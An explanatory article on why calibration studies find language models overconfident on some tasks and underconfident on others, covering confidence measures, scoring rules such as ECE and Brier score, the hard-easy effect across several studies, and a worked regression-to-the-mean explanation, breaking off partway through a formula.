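# Why calibration studies find language models overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others

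## What does it mean to call a language model overconfident or underconfident?

Calibration studies compare stated confidence with how often the answers are right. Meteorologists and psychologists developed the methods by studying people. Researchers now apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by collecting a probability with each answer. The results conflict, sometimes even for the same model. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol overconfident when it judged whether texts contained false or unsupported content. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer questions about land change from satellite images, GPT-6 Sol was underconfident on one group of questions, with a mean confidence of 0.88 and 93.9% of its answers correct.

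Both words are shorthand for the result of a subtraction, and a good deal depends on what goes into it.

### Stated confidence and success probability

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives that its answer is correct. The simplest way to get it is to ask the model, and researchers call the result verbalised confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each four-option question, and explained in the prompt that 100 means certainty and 25 means a random guess. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked instead for a probability for every option, and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1.

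Alternatively, researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and computes a probability for each candidate token before picking one. If the answer is a single letter, researchers can take the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to 1. This works badly when the model reasons in writing first. Michael and colleagues point out that once the text contains "the answer should be C", that sentence distorts the probability of the letter C that follows.

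A claim that a model is overconfident is incomplete unless it specifies how confidence was measured, because a model's token probabilities and its verbal statements can point in opposite directions. In *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026), six open models judged the emotions in short scenes. Their token probabilities averaged between 0.92 and 0.998 while their accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.84, so all six were overconfident by that measure. When the models rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, several were underconfident on the same task. Verbal statements can also be the more overconfident measure. On ten-option questions in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the small model Gemma-3-4B was right 15.7% of the time. Its token probabilities differed from its accuracy by 0.497 on average, and its verbal statements by 0.783.

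Success probability is the true chance that the model answers a given question correctly. Researchers usually can't observe it, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, where they can compute it from US life tables. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within a set number of years of the actual age.

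### Ten answers, scored

In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early experiments, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) call a judge calibrated if, over the long run, the share of propositions that are true equals the probability the judge assigned to them. For example, 80% of the propositions the judge rates at 80% should turn out to be true. If only 70% are true, the judge is overconfident, and if 95% are true, the judge is underconfident. Because the definition applies over the long run, a single wrong answer rated at 80% does not show that the judge is overconfident.

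Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions with four options each. It states a confidence of 0.8 on five of them and 0.6 on the other five, so its mean confidence is 0.7. Here are three ways the answers might turn out.

| | Correct at 0.8 | Correct at 0.6 | Share correct | Bias score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
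| Case B | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Case C | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Write pᵢ for the stated confidence on answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The bias score over n answers is

bias score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ),

which is just mean stated confidence minus the share correct. Positive means overconfident, negative underconfident. In case A it is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. Michael and colleagues, averaging over eleven models and six sets of questions, found a mean confidence of 88% against 79% correct, a bias score of +0.09.

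A calibration curve shows how calibration varies across confidence levels, which the bias score averages out. To draw one, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and plot the share correct in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point is on the diagonal. Case A's points, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), are both below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Both of Case B's points are above it.

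The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the curve down to one number. With n_b answers in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |mean confidence in b − share correct in b|.

Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in every bin in the table, so all three cases have an ECE of 0.2. Because the ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, a reader who sees only the ECE cannot tell the overconfident case A from the underconfident case B. Michael and colleagues report the bias score next to the ECE for this reason. The ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of the bias score, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction.

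Case C has the opposite problem. Its bias score is zero because the model's overconfidence at 0.8 cancels its underconfidence at 0.6. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports similar cancellation in real data from Laya, a model that picks from fixed answers and attaches a probability. The pooled gap was only +0.027, but it combined overconfident and underconfident groups of questions. In one group, the model gave 240 of 270 items a confidence above 0.8, and its confidence on those items exceeded its accuracy by 0.23. *V-ECE* (2026) addresses this cancellation by splitting the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the whole. These parts would be 0.1 and 0.1 for case C, and 0.2 and 0 for case A.

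The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and lower is better. On average a model does best on it by reporting its true chance of being right, and for that reason ffrench-Constant and colleagues made it their main measure. Blind guessing on four options with an honest 25% earns 0.1875. As a measure of calibration alone, though, the Brier score misleads. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a way to split it, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy. With c for the overall share correct,

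Brier score = c(1 − c) + calibration − resolution.

Calibration here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and c. Calibration is 0.04 and resolution is 0.01 in all three cases in the table, so the whole difference between 0.28 and 0.12 comes from c(1 − c), which depends only on how many questions the model got right.

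AUROC instead measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking scores 1. Case C scores 0.38 because the model was right more often when it was less confident.

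Good calibration does not imply good discrimination, or the reverse. For one small vision-language model in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), verbalised and internal confidence look alike on a calibration plot of clean images, but their AUROCs are 0.49 and 0.92 respectively. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found poor calibration with better discrimination. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving open conjectures in geometry before attempting them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its mean estimate was 0.617, but it solved only nine, a success rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, nearly equal to the gap between the mean estimate and the success rate, while the AUROC was 0.714. The estimates were very poor as probabilities but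 still gave some guidance on which problems to try.

Ten answers are too few to judge whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If a model's success probability is 0.7 on every question, the share correct in a batch of ten will typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.14 through chance alone. Even a hundred answers may not be enough. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a judge who says 0.8 when the right figure is 0.7, and 0.2 when it is 0.35. In their preliminary results, such a judge could look perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test up to half the time.

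### Three things called "range"

Much of the dispute over calibration depends on the range of probabilities a study covers, and "range" can refer to the questions, the answer sheet or the analysis.

The task probability range is the span of success probabilities among the questions. LifeEval covers a wide range. On average, the models' guesses had a 9.6% chance of landing within one year of the true age at death and a 92.0% chance of landing within twenty. A set of easy trivia covers only a narrow range of high probabilities. The range matters because researchers often find more overconfidence on hard sets than on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

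The response scale, which is the set of confidence values the model may give, limits which bias scores can occur. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) explains this for the classic two-option task, where confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. Because no confidence below 0.5 is available, the bias score can only be zero or positive if a judge gets half the answers right or fewer, and it can only be zero or negative if the judge gets them all right.

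The range of confidence levels that researchers analyse also affects whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) bases its headline gap only on answers with a stated confidence of 90 to 100, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. The model was overconfident on these answers, but at 98% confidence a model can be underconfident by at most 2 points and overconfident by up to 98, so this range could not have revealed much underconfidence. Khaitan and colleagues restricted the range earlier, when problems were chosen, because the model listed only conjectures it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. They note that this leaves its behaviour below 50% unobserved. For example, their result doesn't show how many problems the model could have solved among those it would have rated at 10%.

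The two studies of GPT-6 Sol differ in more than one of these ways. Liu and colleagues had it choose between two labels, so its confidence could not drop below 0.5, while the agents in *EarthRecord* reported confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions also differed in difficulty, but that alone does not seem to explain the opposite results. On the *EarthRecord* questions that need a map, GPT-6 Sol was underconfident, with 80.4% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.77. It was overconfident in the study by Liu and colleagues, although its accuracy was similar, at 77% to 83% depending on the type of error, averaged evenly over texts with and without the error.

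### Half-range and full-range scales

Lichtenstein and colleagues illustrate the response scales with a question about whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. On a half-range scale, the judge picks one of the two and gives the probability, from 50 to 100%, that the pick is right. With more options, the scale starts lower, at the accuracy of random guessing. On a full-range scale, the judge sees a statement, such as "absinthe is a precious stone", and gives the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it is true.

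The word "overconfident" is ambiguous when answers can range from 0 to 100%. If a judge gives each of a set of statements a 20% chance of being true, and 35% of them turn out to be true, the judge's number was too low, which sounds like underconfidence. But the judge was also 80% sure that each statement was false and was right about only 65% of them, which is overconfidence. A clearer word for this error is over-extremity, which means that the probabilities are closer to 0 or 100% than they should be. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) distinguishes it from over-prediction, where the probabilities are too high across the whole scale.

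Researchers often fold a full-range answer (0% to 100%) into a half-range one (50% to 100%). If p is the probability a judge gives that a statement is true, the folded confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the judge counts as correct when the answer it rated more likely is right. Liu and colleagues do this with their models' verdicts. Folding makes over-extremity visible but can hide over-prediction. Two hypothetical judges illustrate this, each rating half the statements at 20% and half at 80%.

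| | True among those rated 20% | True among those rated 80% | Mean rating minus share true | Bias score after folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-extreme judge | 35% | 65% | 0 | +0.15 |
| Over-predicting judge | 10% | 70% | +0.10 | 0 |

Without folding, the over-extreme judge looks faultless on average, because the errors at the two ends cancel. After folding, the over-predicting judge does.

A model of the calibration curve can estimate both errors at once. It assumes a straight line between the log-odds of the stated probability p and the log-odds of the true frequency q:

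log(q/(1 − q)) = α log(p/(1 − p)) + β.

Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0. An α below 1 indicates over-extremity, and a negative β indicates over-prediction. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices judging whether images of white blood cells showed cancer began with an average α of about 0.29. With that slope and a β of zero, events rated at 90% happen about 65% of the time. Liu and colleagues also report this slope for their models and likewise interpret a value below 1 as overconfidence.

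Two papers can use "overconfidence" for different errors. In HaluEval, one of the tests that Michael and colleagues ran, models rate how likely a ready-made answer is to be correct. Michael and colleagues subtract the share of correct answers, fixed at about 52%, from the mean rating, without folding. A positive score means that the models rated the supplied answers too favourably, which is over-prediction. Liu and colleagues also had models check texts for falsehoods, but they use "overconfidence" to mean too much confidence in whichever verdict the model favoured. A model that accepts too many false answers could therefore be overconfident by the HaluEval score and well calibrated by Liu and colleagues' folded score.

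## Do the same models switch from underconfidence to overconfidence as tasks get harder?

Some models switch from underconfidence to overconfidence as tasks get harder, while others are overconfident on both easy and hard tasks, but more so on hard ones. The fullest evidence comes from Michael and colleagues' preregistered study of eleven models on six question sets. Overall, the models were overconfident by nine points, but the direction of the error varied by question set.

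### Eleven models on six question sets

Five of the eleven are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six are chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All eleven date from 2024 or 2025.

SciQ contains four-option science questions, and BoolQ contains true-or-false trivia. SAT-EN has reading-comprehension questions from the American college entrance exam, and LSAT-AR has five-option logic puzzles from the law school exam. On these sets and LifeEval, the models were prompted to reason briefly before giving an answer and their confidence in it. On HaluEval, they only rated ready-made answers. The table gives averages over the eleven models, calculated from Michael and colleagues' published per-model results, with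 bias scores rounded after subtraction.

| Question set | Questions | Share correct | Mean confidence | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 995 | 96% | 91% | −0.05 |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 94% | 82% | −0.12 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +0.10 |
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 59% | 84% | +0.25 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 53% | 61% | +0.07 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +0.17 |

If every question counts equally, these results average about 81% confidence and 72% correct. Both figures are lower than the published 88% and 79%, but the gap is again nine points. The gap depends heavily on the mix of questions, because two thirds of them come from BoolQ and HaluEval, and the models were overconfident on both.

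Nine of the eleven models were underconfident on both SciQ and SAT-EN and overconfident on LSAT-AR, so the pattern in the average doesn't come from mixing models that are always overconfident with others that are always underconfident. GPT-4o, for example, had bias scores of −0.05 and −0.14 on the two easy sets. On LSAT-AR it averaged 86% confidence and got 36% right, for a bias score of +0.50. The two exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, which was overconfident on all six sets, and GPT-o3, which was underconfident on LSAT-AR as well.

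No model scored close to the 59% average on LSAT-AR. Four of them (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and both Geminis) solved 95 to 97% of the puzzles, and the other seven solved 29 to 45%. The seven low scorers had bias scores between +0.26 and +0.55, while the four high scorers had scores between −0.15 and +0.04. So three of the nine models that switched only just did so, by margins that could be chance on 86 questions. Since every model got the same puzzles, the large overconfidence went with doing badly on them rather than with logic puzzles as such.

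Michael and colleagues also kept only the 86 of 230 puzzles that every model had answered in a usable format. The puzzles they dropped may well have been harder than the ones they kept.

Difficulty does not explain all the results in the table. SAT-EN was slightly harder than SciQ, yet the models were more underconfident on it. They were less accurate on LifeEval than on LSAT-AR, but also much less overconfident. HaluEval's fixed 52% does not measure difficulty. These sets differ in subject, format and number of options, and any of those could affect confidence. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same.

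### How LifeEval works

In LifeEval, a model guesses an American's age at death from the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and states the probability that the guess is close enough. The allowed error, or radius, is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Combinations of sex, age and radius make 808 questions, of which 751 remained after cleaning.

No real person has to die for the researchers to score the answer. The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which list the chance that a man or woman who reaches a given age dies at that age. Write q_i for that chance at age i. For a person who has reached age a, the chance of living to age i is

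S_i = (1 − q_a)(1 − q_{a+1}) … (1 − q_{i−1}),

and the chance that a guess of k is right to within r years is the sum of S_i × q_i over all ages from k − r to k + r.

Suppose a woman has reached 98 and her chance of dying is 0.3 at each age from then on (a made-up rate). A model guesses that she will die at 99, with a radius of one year, which covers ages 98, 99 and 100. The chance that this range is correct is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.657. If the model states a confidence of 0.5, it is underconfident on this question by 0.157.

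LifeEval scores each guess using actuarial probabilities, which gives it an advantage over ordinary tests because luck plays no part in the score. The preregistered plan was to mark each guess right or wrong, and Michael and colleagues list the change among their deviations from that plan.

The study defines a question's difficulty as 1 minus the chance that the best possible guess succeeds. A question with a one-year radius about someone whose sex is the only known fact is very hard, while one with a twenty-year radius about a man who has already reached 80 is easy. Over the whole set, the best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time, and the models' own guesses between 48% and 55%. The models therefore mostly picked sensible ages, and differences in their bias scores come almost entirely from the confidence they stated.

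At the one-year radius, mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance of success was 9.6%. At twenty years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. The bias score went from about +0.25 to −0.12 because confidence rose by only 46 percentage points while the chance of success rose by 82.

### The hard-easy coefficient

To get one number per model, Michael and colleagues ran a regression of overconfidence on difficulty and reported the slope. When the guess is near the best one, the chance of success is roughly 1 − d, where d is the difficulty, so

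bias ≈ confidence − (1 − d).

The coefficient is 0 if a model lowers its confidence by one point for every extra point of difficulty, because its bias is then the same on every question. It is 1 if the model states the same confidence on every question, because its overconfidence then rises by one point per point of difficulty. A coefficient of 0 doesn't imply good calibration, since a model that is 20 points too confident on every question would get 0.

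The five reasoning models averaged 0.168, and the six chat models averaged 0.732. The last column of the table below is about exposure to the life tables.

| Model | Type | LifeEval bias score | Hard-easy coefficient | Answers with strong signs of life-table data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | +0.03 | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | −0.01 | 0.180 | 0.1% |
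| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | +0.10 | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | −0.04 | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | +0.05 | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | +0.10 | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | +0.19 | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | +0.11 | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | +0.27 | 0.996 | 0.0% |

Claude Haiku 3, at 0.996, hardly adjusted its confidence for difficulty. Its confidence averaged 80% and was, on the whole, no lower for a one-year radius than for a twenty-year one. DeepSeek-R1, at 0.053, tracked difficulty almost point for point. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of success showed the same pattern, averaging 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The chat models also rounded more, with multiples of 5% making up 91% of their confidence values,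 compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

A positive coefficient shows that overconfidence grows with difficulty, but a model could still be overconfident, or underconfident, at every level. As a rough check, we can draw a line with each model's slope through its average difficulty and average bias. For nine of the eleven models, the line crosses zero within the test's range of difficulty. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, would stay slightly overconfident on even the easiest questions. The better reasoning models move only a few points either side of zero. Claude Haiku 3 goes from heavy overconfidence at one year to underconfidence at twenty, while stating almost the same confidence throughout.

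The life tables are public, so the models may have learned them in training. Michael and colleagues searched the written reasoning in all 8,261 answers for terms that suggest the tables and found them in three quarters of the answers. Many of these answers only mentioned life expectancy in general terms, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer drew on specific values. It found no evidence of this in 51% of the answers, weak evidence in 27% and strong evidence in 22%. Among the answers without evidence, the average coefficients were 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models, close to the originals, so exposure to the tables doesn't explain the hard-easy effect.

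Recalling the tables might explain why some models avoid most of this shift. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 each had only 35 to 45 answers with no sign of the tables, and GPT-o3's coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412 when only those answers were counted. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a more convincing case, because the judge found no evidence of recall in 692 of its 751 answers, and its coefficient on those was 0.177. A model seems able to follow difficulty fairly well without reciting the tables, although this check could only catch recall that appeared in the written reasoning.

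The low coefficients also may not generalise because LifeEval questions make their difficulty easy to see. A one-year radius is plainly harder to hit than a twenty-year one, but a logic puzzle has no such obvious sign of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did well on LifeEval, but on LSAT-AR it averaged 81% confidence with 42% correct. The remaining hard-easy effect on LifeEval does not necessarily show a real fault in the models, because imperfect confidence can produce some of this pattern by statistics alone.

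### Earlier results, and a comparison with people

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, reported the hard-easy effect in Llama-3-70B, Claude-3-Sonnet and GPT-4o before Michael and colleagues described it as a new finding in AI. Xu, Wen and colleagues used physics, chemistry and biology questions at three levels: high school and college questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and expert questions from GPQA, written by people who had or were studying for doctorates.

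The levels did not predict the models' accuracy well. Llama-3-70B answered 90% of the college biology questions correctly but only 60% of the high school physics questions. Xu and colleagues therefore also plotted confidence against actual accuracy. They found underconfidence on easy material and overconfidence on hard material, as in people, but the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. The human data came from a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy. Xu and colleagues could not obtain the original questions, so the models answered different ones, and the slopes of confidence against accuracy are only roughly comparable.

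The method used to elicit confidence made a large difference. In the ordinary method, the model answers a question and rates its confidence in the answer. In the paper's own method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, the model sees ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly. It answers them in response to a separate prompt.

With the ordinary method, the models showed hardly any underconfidence on easy tasks. On high school and college biology, where they got 87 to 96% right, the expected calibration error was between 1.4 and 4.2 points, and the size of the bias score cannot exceed that error. On expert physics and chemistry, where they got 29 to 43% right, the error was between 43 and 56 points. The models went from nearly calibrated to badly overconfident, which is a hard-easy effect but barely a switch from underconfidence to overconfidence.

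Underconfidence is clear with the answer-free method. On college biology, Llama-3-70B and Claude-3-Sonnet both answered about 90% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 17.1 points. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 10 or 11 of those points, so at least part of the error must be underconfidence. On expert physics, the same method cut the error from 47.0 to 16.7 points for Llama-3-70B and from 55.6 to 16.7 for Claude-3-Sonnet. It seems to have lowered confidence on easy and hard questions alike, which improved calibration on the hard ones but worsened it on the easy ones.

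Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on two sets of 100 open-ended questions. When asked to answer a batch of questions and estimate its score, it estimated 78% for both sets but scored 74% on one and 36% on the other.

### Standard and hard tasks across twelve models

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Beyond Confidence*. They gave twelve models 38 tasks, divided into a standard subset and a hard one. The standard subset comes from BIG-Bench, an older collection of varied tests, and the hard subset includes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

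Only one of the twelve models switched: Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from slightly underconfident on the standard tasks (a bias score of −0.025) to overconfident on the hard subset (+0.196). The other eleven were overconfident on both, from a small version of GPT-5.2 (+0.108 and +0.372) to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 Instruct (+0.408 and +0.629). All twelve had higher bias scores on the hard subset, by between 0.12 and 0.40, and the average rose from about +0.20 to +0.42.

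The one change of sign, in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, could depend on how ratings were converted to probabilities. Bhattacharyya and colleagues rescaled each model's 1-to-10 ratings to run from 0 to 1. If a model uses the whole scale, a rating of 7 becomes 0.67. Reading it as 70% instead would add 0.03, which is more than the 0.025 by which Claude 4.5 Sonnet was underconfident. The rise of 0.22 between the subsets is far too large to come from the choice of conversion.

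Grading could have contributed to the rise, though. The standard tasks include word unscrambling, chess puzzles and proverb translation, while the hard ones include competitive programming, moral comparisons and questions in Zulu and Wolof. For many of them, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly, so a right answer in different words counted as an error, and the model's confidence in it counted as overconfidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching may be stricter than the usual grading of Humanity's Last Exam. On 43 moral comparisons, a small part of the hard subset, only one of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's answers was marked correct, compared with 44% of GPT-5.2 mini's. That looks more like a formatting problem than a failure of judgement.

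### Do newer models still do it?

The studies so far mostly tested models that have since been replaced. The closest to a replication on newer models is *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which tested models as agents that complete computing tasks by typing commands. Before starting, each model estimated its probability of success from the task description alone. It then attempted every task 32 times, so the researchers could estimate its actual probability of success instead of relying on a single pass or fail. The tasks came from two benchmarks, the easier OpenThoughts-TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

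| Model | Success, easier set | Success, harder set | Bias score, easier set | Bias score, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 62.3% | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 31.5% | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 21.6% | +0.38 | +0.41 |

All three models were more overconfident on the harder benchmark, but only by two or three points, while their success rates fell by 10 to 24 points. Dividing the rise in overconfidence by the fall in success rate gives roughly 0.1 to 0.2, close to the reasoning models' coefficients on LifeEval. The two benchmarks contain only 100 and 89 tasks, so changes in overconfidence this small could be due to chance. None of the three models was underconfident on either benchmark, which may be because neither was easy enough. Even GLM-5.2, the strongest model, failed more than a quarter of its attempts on the easier one.

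A model's confidence can follow difficulty on average and still be far off on a single task. Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 also estimated 88% and succeeded 26 times.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a much stronger effect in a model trained specifically for calibration. They rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, for correct answers and subtracted the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier set of mathematics problems, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

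They trace this to the confidence values the model produces before training. Qwen3-8B and two other small models all stated a few high values nearly all the time, and gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. This kind of training works by trial and error, so it can only reinforce values that the model produces. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the process, that the update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. A model that outputs 0.9 almost every time rarely outputs 0.3 on a hard problem, so the lower value is rarely rewarded. In support of this explanation, they found that first teaching the model to use the whole range of values made its average confidence on different tasks correlate more strongly with its accuracy. The explanation fits Claude Haiku 3's flat 80% on LifeEval, though nobody has tested it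 on that model.

The evidence on the leading models of 2026 is piecemeal. Khaitan and colleagues found ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra overconfident at every level of confidence it stated, but they tested only open conjectures, with no easy set for comparison. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* compares questions with clean evidence to questions with buried evidence. Burying the evidence hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, whose most confident answers were right 82.9% of the time with clean evidence and 81.4% with buried evidence, at practically the same confidence. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence. This shift is in the same direction as the hard-easy effect, but the model was not underconfident when the evidence was clean.

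*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), on the other hand, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated, with a bias of +0.1 points, and that Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. In an earlier round of the same test, in June 2026, most models were overconfident, by up to 29 points. So GPT-5.6 Sol has looked well calibrated on portraits and overconfident on questions about evidence. This difference could be a hard-easy effect, but the tasks have so little in common that difficulty is only one of several possible reasons.

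At least one fairly recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not switch. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found it underconfident on all four of their question types, which range from arithmetic to questions that nobody could answer without having been there.

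## How can a well-calibrated judge look biased in opposite directions on two sets of questions?

A judge, whether a person or a model, can be perfectly calibrated on a mixture of questions and still be overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones. This happens whenever the judge can only partly tell which questions are hard.

### Two types of question and an unreliable cue

Suppose a judge answers 1,000 questions. Its success probability is 0.9 on half of them and 0.6 on the other half. The judge can't see a question's type directly, but it has a cue, such as the topic or a familiar phrase, that identifies the type correctly 80% of the time.

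| | Easy questions (0.9) | Hard questions (0.6) | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue points to easy | 400 | 100 | 360 + 60 = 420 | 0.84 |
| Cue points to hard | 100 | 400 | 90 + 240 = 330 | 0.66 |

The judge does best by reporting 0.84 when the cue points to an easy question and 0.66 when it points to a hard one. Each report matches the share of correct answers among questions with that cue, so the bias score and the ECE are both zero.

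Now a researcher who knows the types splits the test into a hard half and an easy half. On the hard half, the judge reports a confidence of 0.66 on 400 questions and 0.84 on 100, for a mean of 0.696. Only 60% of those answers are correct, so the judge is overconfident by 9.6 points. On the easy half, its mean confidence is 0.804 and 90% of its answers are correct, so it is underconfident by 9.6 points. The judge treated both halves the same way, and the biases appeared because the researcher sorted the questions using information the judge didn't have.

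The example assumes the judge doesn't know about the split. If it knew that every question was hard, it could ignore the cue, report 0.6 throughout and have no bias. So whether a bias on a hard test is a fault depends partly on what the judge could have known about the test.

Sometimes the judge could not have known that it was likely to be wrong. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) asked 200 people which of two American cities has more inhabitants, such as Denver or Phoenix. Their confidence averaged 75%, but on questions like these they were right only 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who knew they were more likely wrong than right about a pair would have picked the other city.

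### The line and its crossover

Plotting the judge's mean confidence against its success probability gives two points, (0.6, 0.696) and (0.9, 0.804). The line through them has the form

mean confidence = a + b × p,

where p is the success probability. The slope b is 0.108/0.3 = 0.36, so confidence rises by only 0.36 points for each point of success probability. That is compression. The intercept a is 0.48.

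Subtracting p gives the bias at each level of difficulty:

bias = a − (1 − b)p.

The bias is zero at the crossover, p = a/(1 − b), which is 0.48/0.64 = 0.75 in the example. If b is below 1, the judge is overconfident on questions harder than the crossover and underconfident on easier ones. Because the line is straight, the bias score on a whole test depends only on the test's average success probability. Here is the same judge, reporting in the same way, on five tests with different shares of hard questions.

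| Share of hard questions | Average success probability | Mean confidence | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.600 | 0.696 | +0.096 |
| 75% | 0.675 | 0.723 | +0.048 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.825 | 0.777 | −0.048 |
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.804 | −0.096 |

A calibrated judge always switches between overconfidence and underconfidence at the average success probability of the mixture of questions on which it is calibrated. Its mean confidence over that mixture equals the share correct, so the line relating confidence to success probability must pass through that point. A researcher who draws most questions from one side of the point will find a bias in one direction.

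A judge that really is overconfident has a higher crossover. If the judge in the example added 10 points to every report, a would be 0.58 and the crossover would move to about 0.91. The judge would then be overconfident by 19.6 points on the hard half and 0.4 points on the easy half, so no mixture of the two would make it look underconfident. Most of the twelve models in the 38-task comparison were likewise overconfident on the standard tasks and more so on the hard ones.

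The crossover can lie above 1, and then no test is easy enough to produce underconfidence. The line through GLM-5.2's results on the two sets of command-line tasks has a crossover of about 1.4, but its slope is too uncertain to conclude that the model would be overconfident on everything.

LifeEval's hard-easy coefficient is roughly 1 − b, so the averages Michael and colleagues report correspond to a b of about 0.83 for the reasoning models and 0.27 for the chat models.

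### Regression to the mean

The slope is below 1 because of regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. If a researcher selects hard questions, which have an extremely low success probability, the judge's confidence on them is also low, but not as low.

With r for the correlation between confidence and success probability across questions, the slope is

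b = r × (standard deviation of confidence / standard deviation of success probability).

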